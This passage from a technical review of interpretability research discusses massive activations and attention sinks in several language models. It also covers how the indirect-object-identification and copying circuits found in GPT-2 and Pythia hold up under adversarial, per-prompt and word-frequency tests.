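| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | none to remove |

LLaMA-2-7B does collapse, and so do several other models. But Phi-4's perplexity rises by only 2.5% and OPT-6.7B's doesn't change, although both models have massive activations. These values are therefore indispensable only in some models, which testing more sentences on LLaMA-2-7B could not have revealed.

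Neither a model's family nor its size predicts the outcome. Perplexity rises by 11% in Gemma-2-9B, but from 8.05 to 101.73 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Among the Gemma-3 models, it rises from 6.88 to 172.25 in the 4-billion-parameter model but stays within 5% of its original value in the 1-billion and 12-billion models. Owen and colleagues found a weak tendency for damage to be greatest where the massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and then fall sharply at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. Gemma-7B breaks this pattern, and they know of no reliable way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

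The test itself may explain some of the difference. It sets the values to zero only once, at the layer where they first qualify as massive. In LLaMA-2-7B this removes nearly everything, because a single block has just added the whole amount. In OPT and Phi-2 the values build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they increase in several steps. Later layers in these three models can add more, so the test may remove only part of the total. All three are among the models that the test barely affects. A fairer comparison would set the values to zero in every layer. Until someone does that, calling their removal harmless slightly overstates these results.

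Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, although its predecessor, OLMo-7B, has them and its performance collapses without them. A likely reason is the newer model's design. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) notes that OLMo-2 normalizes the output of each attention block instead of its input. If massive activations are useful because of the normalization just before attention, as the amplifier account suggests, they would be of little use in a model without that step.

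### The BOS token in front of the sentence

Sun and colleagues left out the BOS token by default, although most models are meant to receive one. The omission doesn't harm LLaMA-2-7B. Owen and colleagues measured its perplexity as 5.12 without the token and 5.13 with it. They also ran the summer sentence through all 18 models with and without the token. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, massive activations appear only when a BOS token precedes "Summer". In the Gemma-3 models, they remain without the token but are much smaller.

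So the same sentence in the same model can support opposite claims about whether massive activations exist, depending on whether the input includes the BOS token, which most readers wouldn't think of as part of the sentence. A researcher who followed the original default would have found no massive activations in Gemma-2-9B or Gemma-7B, but that result is a poor guide to how these models normally work, because they barely function as language models without the token. On WikiText, leaving it out raises the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B from 6.38 to 122.60, and that of Gemma-7B from 6.40 to about 311 million.

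The BOS token also affects which tokens become attention sinks. Owen and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with one billion parameters. Without a BOS token, its attention was split between the first word and the full stop, much as in the original analysis of LLaMA2-7B. With a BOS token, attention concentrated on that token in all layers. The full stop is therefore a sink in this model partly because the BOS token is missing.

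In one test, researchers replace massive activations with their average. The BOS token is the same in every text and can attend only to itself, so its hidden states are also the same in every text. Each of its activations therefore already equals its average, and replacing them can't change perplexity. For this token, an unchanged perplexity isn't evidence that the model tolerates small changes.

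The runs without a BOS token are more informative because the first token varies. LLaMA-2-7B still passes, with a perplexity of 5.12 before and after. LLaMA-3.2-1B's perplexity rises slightly on C4, a collection of web text, from 14.56 to 14.78. Gemma-3-12B's rises from 24.91 to 26.75. Treating massive activations as constants is a good approximation for LLaMA-2-7B and a somewhat rougher one for the other two models.

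In the original paper, Sun and colleagues write that they computed the averages for their version of this test on 100 sequences from RedPajama. Owen and colleagues report that the code for that version took its token positions from a single sentence. Both could be right, since the code could have inserted averages from 100 texts at positions taken from one. The question hardly matters for LLaMA2-13B, because its massive activations occur only at the first token, which is in the same place in every text.

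### Attention sinks without massive activations

On the summer sentence, the tokens with massive activations are also the attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, the large values could plausibly cause this concentration of attention through normalization and the keys. To find out whether sinks require massive activations, researchers have to train models in which one could occur without the other.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this with their 7-billion-parameter models. They count a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token sequence receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The table gives the share of heads that meet this criterion and the largest activation.

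| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
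| Standard, trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each number separately, so it can't turn a list with two huge values into a nearly constant one. Yet the model that uses it has more sinks than the standard model, and it still directs attention to the first token. It must do so by some other route. The normalization variants point the same way, since they cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 or more and leave the share of sinks almost unchanged. (The values of 520 and 153 are still above 100. Whether they count as massive depends on the median, which the comparison doesn't give.)

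The last row shows the reverse separation. When the model trained only on predictions late in a text, sinks became much rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold. I would treat this row with more caution, 

because the researchers measured sinks in 64-token sequences, and this model's training never scored its predictions at such early positions.

The gate in the fifth row is a learned multiplier that can turn down a head's output depending on the current hidden state. It removes most of the sinks, which fits a common explanation of their function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, explains that attention weights must add up to one even when a head has no relevant token to attend to. A sink that carries little information can absorb the surplus weight, and a gate makes this unnecessary. The survey also lists sinks in BERT,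 an older model without a causal mask, where they occur at special markers that frame or separate the text. Isolation at the first position is therefore only one way a token can become a sink.

*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the 2026 conference version of the work on these 7-billion-parameter models, concludes that the two phenomena occur together mainly because of the standard normalization design. Their separation seems well established for models trained with this recipe, but the effect of each individual change is less certain. The Gemma-3 models also normalize before and after their blocks, yet Owen and colleagues report activations above 65,536 in them, too large for a common 16-bit number format. An extra normalization step evidently doesn't keep activations small in every model.

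Owen and colleagues also retested the remedy that Sun and colleagues had tried in GPT-2, an extra learned key and value in every head. It again reduced the massive activations in GPT-2, though the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It failed in their one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where the largest activation was 1,416 without the extra vectors and 1,512 with them. Attention went to the extra vectors in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the BOS token. The GPT-2 result therefore supports the idea that models develop massive activations because they lack an explicit attention bias, but the LLaMA result does not.

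Adler and colleagues used statistics from two million tokens of web text to predict how each token's average hidden state changes from layer to layer in two Llama models. Their predictions for Llama-3.2-3B were badly wrong, especially at line breaks, punctuation and other tokens that mark boundaries, so they checked whether attention sinks were responsible. Boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content words, but their median magnitude in the massive-activation dimensions was about the same (0.71, compared with 0.73 for content words).

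A median may not reflect a few extreme cases. If only the first full stop in each text had massive activations, thousands of later ones would outweigh it. Adler and colleagues looked for a separate group of boundary tokens with high values and found none. Values were only 1.2 to 1.8 times higher at the beginnings and ends of phrases and sentences. This doesn't contradict the finding about the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, which is a different model, but it does mean that the full stop after "warm" in the summer sentence is a poor guide to the typical full stop in a long text.

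### Models that mix two kinds of attention

LLaMA2-7B compares each token with every earlier token in every layer, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. Many newer models use this full attention in only some layers. The rest use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* examines the summer sentence in these hybrids and checks the results on 500 other texts, including scientific articles, Python code and texts in several languages.

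Massive activations stay nearly constant through most of LLaMA2-7B, but in hybrids with few full-attention layers they rise just before each full-attention layer and fall again afterwards. In one model, layer 11 adds a large value to a token, the token becomes a sink in layer 12, which uses full attention, and layer 12 then cancels most of the value. Across ten models in which one layer in twelve uses full attention, the sink token's activation peaked immediately before full attention in at least 99.4% of cases.

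The spikes merge as more layers use full attention. In one hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, the activation between spikes averaged 18% of spike height when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. A model that uses full attention in every layer has the familiar plateau. The researchers also trained small hybrids with a single full-attention layer at different depths, and the spike moved with the layer. This is good evidence that the plateau on the summer sentence comes from LLaMA2-7B's design rather than being a general property of language models.

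Massive activations matter for performance, but how essential they seem can depend on the benchmark as well as the model. In six hybrids, the researchers set the four largest activations at the first token to zero before each full-attention layer. Mean accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge, it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, while on a test of finding a detail in a long text it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. Zeroing four random activations instead made little difference in the two models where they tried it.

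The same spikes and plateaus appear in 12 publicly available hybrids with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. They stay at the same layers across different kinds of text, but their heights vary.

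## The sentence about Mary and John, and a circuit drawn from one kind of sentence

Almost any text produces massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, so a sentence about the weather worked as well as any other. But a circuit is specific to a particular task, so researchers can only observe it on text that involves that task. One simple task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something.

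Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured the circuit on prompts from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", with the two names at the start in either order. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. The sentence about Mary and John only illustrates the task. It fits none of the templates, though the closest one differs by beginning with "After" instead of "When".

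Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. This test is lenient because it compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. That accuracy is probably below 99.3% because a word such as "the" sometimes scores higher than both names.

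### Detect, suppress, copy

In the example, the circuit works as follows:

1. **Detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John". Others get there by a detour: an earlier head has copied information about "John" to the next token, "went", and these heads attend to "went". Both routes leave a signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and where it first stood.
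2. **Suppress it.** At the final "to", another group of heads attends to the second "John" and copies the signal to "to". There it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. **Copy the other name.** These later heads attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, and both counts start at zero.

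| Class | Heads | Function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal from the second "John" to the final "to" |
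| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each prompt they made a second one with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no right answer. They then used a method they call path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on the second prompt, but only along a chosen route, such as straight to the logits. If the logit difference fell, the head had been raising it along that route. Three heads stood out as direct contributors to the right name. Next they looked for heads that affect the queries of those three, and then for heads that affect what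 the S-inhibition heads pass on.

A separate test checked whether the name movers copy names in general. The researchers took the hidden state of a name after the first feed-forward block and calculated what a name mover would output if it attended to that name alone. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is unusually direct support for an invariance claim about a component, although it covers only the names they tried.

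The suppression signal could encode the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from altered prompts. Some prompts had random names in the same positions, and others had the first two names swapped. The table shows the average logit difference after patching.

| Name that the signal refers to | Original position | Swapped position |
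|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values are close to

2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position thus matters more than twice as much as the name itself. A signal with the wrong position makes the model prefer "John" even when the signal refers to the right name.

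### What the first tests already showed

To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages over the three-name prompts from the same template. The logit difference was then about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. They left the feed-forward blocks unchanged in this test. When they removed every feed-forward block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the behaviour also depends on these blocks, whose role the circuit doesn't describe.

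Surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over their function. An ablation with little effect therefore doesn't show that a component was inactive in the normal run.

A circuit can perform well and still leave out heads the model would use. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed by whole class. But when the researchers searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the model's average performance about as well as the published one, although removing random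 heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3.2 on 98 prompts and −1.8 on the other two. Its average is 3.1, the same as the published circuit's, but it picks the wrong name twice. Comparing the circuit's average with the model's can hide errors too, because prompts where the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's can cancel those where it is lower.

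### Repeating both names

The three steps suggest that the model should fail if "Mary" is repeated too, because removing all repeated names leaves nothing to copy. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." before John hands over the drink. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model preferred "John" in 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the failures.

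The result supports the account, because it shows the model depends on detecting repeats. But the model still gave "Mary" the higher probability in more than three quarters of cases, which the three steps can't explain.

Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran the circuit on its own. They used 200 prompts of each kind and inserted "Mary was happy." in one variant and "Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench." in the other.

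| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit keeps working on prompts designed to defeat it, and it does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. This mismatch, a ratio of 2.586, is a failure because a circuit is meant to behave like the full model.

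Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a mechanism they call S2 hacking. S2 is the second occurrence of the subject, here the second "John". The mechanism results from how researchers run a circuit on its own, keeping the circuit's connections and replacing everything the others carry with averages. On the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats. It leaves out the matching connections from every other token because those had little effect.

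Those missing connections matter when "Mary" is repeated. In the full model, the heads detect both repeats, and S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", so some of the suppression falls on "Mary", the right answer. In the isolated circuit, the ablation replaces the signal from the second "Mary" with averages, so head 8.6 attends to the second "John" more than twice as much as to the second "Mary". The suppression then falls mainly on "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

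The original prompts could not reveal this because "John" is the only name to detect in them. Adding more names, places or objects to the same templates wouldn't have helped.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits the full model uses on the new prompts. For prompts with "Mary" twice, they restored ten connections, which carry the second "Mary" to the duplicate and previous token heads. This lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, only slightly closer to the full model's 2.118. Prompts with "Mary" three times needed another ten connections. All 26 original heads stayed in the circuit, and another round of path patching found no new name movers. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the same heads for all three kinds of prompt. This seems well supported, although the extended circuits reproduce only a little over three quarters of the model's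 performance.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may partly explain the choice. Both the model and the extended circuit also do better when "Mary" comes first. Head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name appears first, and Nainani and colleagues think the choice may begin with this head.

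### Searching for the worst prompts

Nainani and colleagues changed the form of the prompt. A circuit can also fail on prompts of the original form, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for such failures. They compared what the circuit and the full model predict for each prompt and looked at the largest discrepancies as well as the average. As a measure they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

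Σ M(t) · log(M(t) / C(t)), summed over all tokens t

where M(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, and C(t) is the probability the circuit gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two agree completely. If the model is certain of a name, a divergence of 3 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 5%.

They replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from a second prompt instead of averages. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 second prompts, for a million pairs. They tested the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

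In the original tests of the IOI circuit, the second prompt had the same place and object as the first. The main experiment dropped this restriction, and a further experiment restored it, along with similar restrictions for the other two circuits.

| Circuit | Any second prompt: mean | Any second prompt: maximum | Matched second prompt: mean | Matched second prompt: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
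| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The circuit does worst on an ordinary-looking IOI prompt: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's first choice is "Tiffany". With signals from a prompt about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, the circuit's first choice is "them", and "Tiffany" isn't among its top three.

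The average divergence is almost nine times smaller with matched prompts, so most of it comes from the mismatch and not from a failure to identify the right name. One could object that mixing the prompts so freely is unfair, since a second prompt about a drink in a garden changes the place and the object as well as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that these changes shouldn't matter because the published explanation mentions neither the place nor the object, which is a reasonable challenge to that explanation.

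The matched results are therefore the better test of the original claim, and the average doesn't show how badly the circuit does on some pairs. Half of the pairs have a divergence below 0.42 and 99% are below 2.49, but the worst is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst matched cases listed, the full model correctly picks the name that occurs once, while the circuit picks the repeated name. When Jacob gives away a necklace after an outing with Stephen, for instance, the circuit answers "Jacob". On these prompts, the circuit gives the answer that the suppression step is supposed to prevent, rather than just a weaker preference for the correct one.

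uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A breakdown of all the pairs by object supports the pattern, but the explanation remains a guess. The prompts use only eight objects, and four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball. Those ten pairs also have something else in common. In each, a woman's name is the right answer and all the names in the second prompt are typically men's, so gender may play a part as well.

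Finding rare failures takes many prompts. According to a formula in the paper, 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile from above with 95% confidence, if the researcher uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. For the 99.9th percentile, with a narrower margin and 99.9% confidence, the number rises to 31,236. The million pairs in the main experiment aren't independent, because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts.

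The greater-than circuit shows that a circuit can do well even in its worst cases. On its ten worst unmatched pairs, its top prediction was still the same as the full model's. Those pairs combine a very late year, such as 1694, with a very early one, which is where one would expect the largest divergence.

### Tracing a circuit from one run

If the circuit fits some prompts better than others, the model may not use the same circuit for all of them. Wang and colleagues could not have noticed this easily, because they averaged their measurements over prompts from all the templates. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every prompt. Its method, ACC++, refines an earlier one called attention-causal communication and needs only one run of the model per prompt, without a second prompt or any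 patching.

The method asks why a head attends from one token to another. Leaving aside details that vary between models, the attention score between positions d and s is

x(d) · Ω · x(s)

where x(d) and x(s) are the hidden states the head receives, and Ω is a matrix made from the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions u(k) and v(k), each with a strength σ(k). The score then becomes

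Σ σ(k) · (x(d) · u(k)) · (v(k) · x(s)), summed over k

Each pair of directions acts as a channel through which earlier parts of the model can influence the head. Since a hidden state is the sum of everything that earlier components added, the score divides into separate contributions, one for each component and channel. Franco and colleagues call what a component writes into a channel a signal. They trace a circuit as follows:

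1. Find the components that directly affect the logit of the right name.
2. For each attention head among them, pick out the tokens it attends to strongly and estimate how much each signal contributes to that attention. The estimate takes into account that all the tokens compete for a fixed total of attention.
3. Remove the signals from the calculation, largest first, until the attention weight falls below 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. At the end of a 14-token prompt, the threshold is about 0.18. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.
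4. Move to the components that wrote these signals and repeat the procedure until no earlier attention is left to explain.

Step 3 shows that the signals affect attention, but not whether they affect the answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately on an older set of IOI prompts. Changing the signals substantially affected the models' performance, while changing random signals affected it much less.

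### Name order, wording or neither

The main experiment used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The right answer is the first name in the order ABBA ("Mary and John … John") and the second in BABA ("John and Mary … John"). Franco and colleagues ran these prompts through GPT-2 small, the similarly sized Pythia-160M from the research group EleutherAI, and Google's larger Gemma-2 2B. They traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly, so the results don't cover how the models fail.

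To compare two circuits, they treated each as a set of connections, labelled by channel, and calculated the Jaccard distance:

1 − (number of shared elements / number of elements in either set)

If two circuits have four connections each and share two, they have six distinct connections in total, so their distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. A clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits that were close together.

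In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clear groups, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, the circuits group by wording, and name order hardly matters. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits tend to separate by name order, but not cleanly, and some groups mix both name orders and wordings. Even when prompts share a template, Gemma's circuits differ almost as much as they do across the whole set. No model has a single circuit for all the prompts, and a grouping that works for one model doesn't work for another.

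The groups are more distinct when the comparison includes the channels than when it includes only the heads or only the connections between them. Much of the variation is therefore in what the components pass to each other, which a list of heads like the one from 2022 can't show.

Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. In GPT-2 small, head 5.9 receives almost the same signals in both representative circuits. Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receives signals much like those head 4.7 receives in the ABBA circuit, so different heads may fill similar roles. Name mover 9.9 belongs to both circuits, but its incoming signals in the two circuits point in partly opposite directions.

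To find out what this difference means, the researchers had a language model describe the signals. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 uses the match to attend to "Kelly". On the ABBA prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name, "Justin", is the first item, and the circuit relies on more general signals about parallel and repeated structures.

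If these descriptions are right, the model suppresses the repeated name and, in one name order, also marks the correct one. Wang and colleagues had assumed that the keys at the correct name carried little task-specific information, and they concentrated on the queries. The descriptions are tentative, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed the researchers' test of whether a description fits better than chance.

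### The case against averaging first

Franco and colleagues argue that averaging over prompts can merge different mechanisms into one. Suppose half the prompts use heads A and B, and the other half use A and C. After averaging, B and C look about half as important as A. A researcher might then report a circuit of A, B and C, although the model never uses all three together. Or the researcher might set a higher threshold, keep only A and miss part of the mechanism on every prompt. The reported circuit would also change if the next sample contained more prompts of one kind, and Franco and colleagues suggest this may be one reason circuit-finding methods give unstable results.

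Their alternative is to trace prompts one at a time, group the circuits and only then summarize each group. This makes the individual prompt the basic unit of study, but one prompt still isn't enough. A trace of the sentence about Mary and John wouldn't show whether its circuit is typical of all IOI prompts, of ABBA prompts or only of prompts with "went to the store". It took thousands of traces to find that the answer differs between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

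Prompts in different groups may still use the same mechanism. In Pythia-160M, prompts with "working at" and "commuting to" fall into different groups, yet the groups' representatives mostly use the same heads with closely matching signals. Some of the split in GPT-2 small may also reflect one mechanism with two settings. Wang and colleagues had found that the suppression signal depends mainly on position, and that swapping the first two names reverses its effect. The name to avoid is the second one in ABBA prompts and the first in BABA prompts, so the signals that reach head 9.9 should differ even if the head uses them in the same way. The marking of "Kelly" as the second item is stronger evidence for two mechanisms, because the ABBA circuit has no equally specific signal for the right name.

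## Copying tasks, and circuits that differ by input but compute the same thing

When two prompts give different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the method may have found two versions of the same one. It is hard to tell which with the sentence about Mary and John, because changing the name order or the wording also changes the problem slightly. A copying task avoids this difficulty because its rule stays the same whatever the words are. Given "A B C D ... A B C", where each letter stands for an arbitrary word, a model should answer "D", because D came after "A B C" the first time.

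Models usually copy with two kinds of attention head that also occur in the indirect object circuit. A previous token head records at D that the word before it was C. At the final C, an induction head attends to D, because it followed an earlier C, and raises D's logit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the words in this task were and checked whether the circuits changed.

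### Seventy-five circuits for one rule

Each prompt has 21 tokens: five words, the target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, one of four based on how often words occur in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to frequency. Every word is a single lowercase token, and all four bands have the same mix of word lengths.

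Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using five conditions and three fresh sets of prompts for each condition. Each circuit comes from 1,050 prompts rather than a single one. The four larger models get at least 92.9% of the answers right in every condition. The smallest gets only 30% to 67% right in the four bands, and its results are less reliable.

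### How pruning picks one path out of several

The extraction algorithm, called ACDC, treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge means that one component's output is part of what a later component receives. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges. ACDC removes most of them as follows:

1. Run the model on each prompt and on a corrupted version, in which random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to copy.
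2. Start with the whole graph and work backwards from the output. Take one edge and make it carry its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the prediction is now from the full model's, using the KL divergence. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Go to the next edge, leaving the earlier removals in place.

(The paper's formula compares the whole divergence with τ instead of the rise. That can't be the rule in practice, because the finished circuits have divergences more than 150 times larger than τ.)

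The last step makes the outcome sensitive to small differences. Suppose edges P and Q each carry enough information to copy the word, and τ is 0.0010. On common words, removing P raises the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. Q is then the only path left, and removing it would raise the divergence far above τ, so ACDC keeps it. On rare words, removing P raises the divergence by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps P and removes Q instead. The resulting circuits differ, although the model has both paths in both cases.

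Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, provide direct evidence that the order in which ACDC visits heads affects which edges it keeps. They ran it on the indirect object task in GPT-2 and changed only the order of the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges occurred in all of them. In the copying study, the edges that occurred in only one condition also tended to be borderline cases. When a different method ranked all edges by importance, 59% to 84% of these edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

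### Different edges, similar performance

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the edges of circuits by their Jaccard similarity. In Pythia-1.4B, the average similarity was 0.366 for two circuits from different word-frequency bands and 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. Across the five models, the gap between these two averages was 0.013 to 0.032. The gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, so word frequency does affect which edges are in the circuit, but drawing new prompts from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as drawing them from a different band.

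The next test was to run each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. The table gives its accuracy.

| Model | On the circuit's own condition | On other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". The circuits look specialized for different inputs, but tests of their function show no reliable sign of specialization.

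The averages hide one sizeable difference. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7% on the lower ones. This is probably because the low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the high-frequency circuits' edges. The smaller circuits could use the same mechanism and still lack edges that rare words need, but the two kinds of circuit are not interchangeable in practice.

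The circuits also share a core of edges, but how much performance it recovers depends on how strictly "shared" is defined. Edges found in all five conditions recover 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Edges found in at least three of the five recover at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This pattern would be expected if each extraction picks a slightly different set of paths, because an edge missing from just one circuit by chance is excluded from the set found in all five.

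To test the remaining edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues added band-specific edges to the strict core and compared the accuracy gains on the same band and on other bands. In Pythia-1.4B the gains were 0.756 and 0.733, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Across the models, the figure ranged from 81% to 97%. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the same-band gain equals the entire accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added every edge outside the strict core, including edges that most bands share. If so, the high percentages confirm that whole circuits transfer but are little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

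A circuit still has an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on its own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to values from the corrupted run, because the advantage disappears when they set the removed edges to zero instead. For the three largest models, this evidence is weak because they can hardly do the task with so many zeros. When average values replaced the removed edges, the advantage in these models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization therefore remains possible.

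They also patched hidden states directly, without using a circuit, by copying the final token's hidden state from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. At the best layer, every model except the smallest then gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Patching within a band worked equally well. But in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the best layer is at or next to the end of the network, where the hidden state almost completely determines the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found the answer.

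Word frequency has one clear effect, which is that predictions settle later for rare words. Applying the unembedding matrix to the final token's hidden state after each layer shows the prediction settling at 61% to 72% of the model's depth for common words and at 78% to 90% for rare ones. The circuits reproduce this delay, and its cause is unknown.

A smaller replication used grammar instead of copying. The models chose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, as in "The key near the cabinets". The circuits again differed in structure but transferred well, and the edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Here, low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and high-frequency circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

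### Keeping an edge or keeping a whole component

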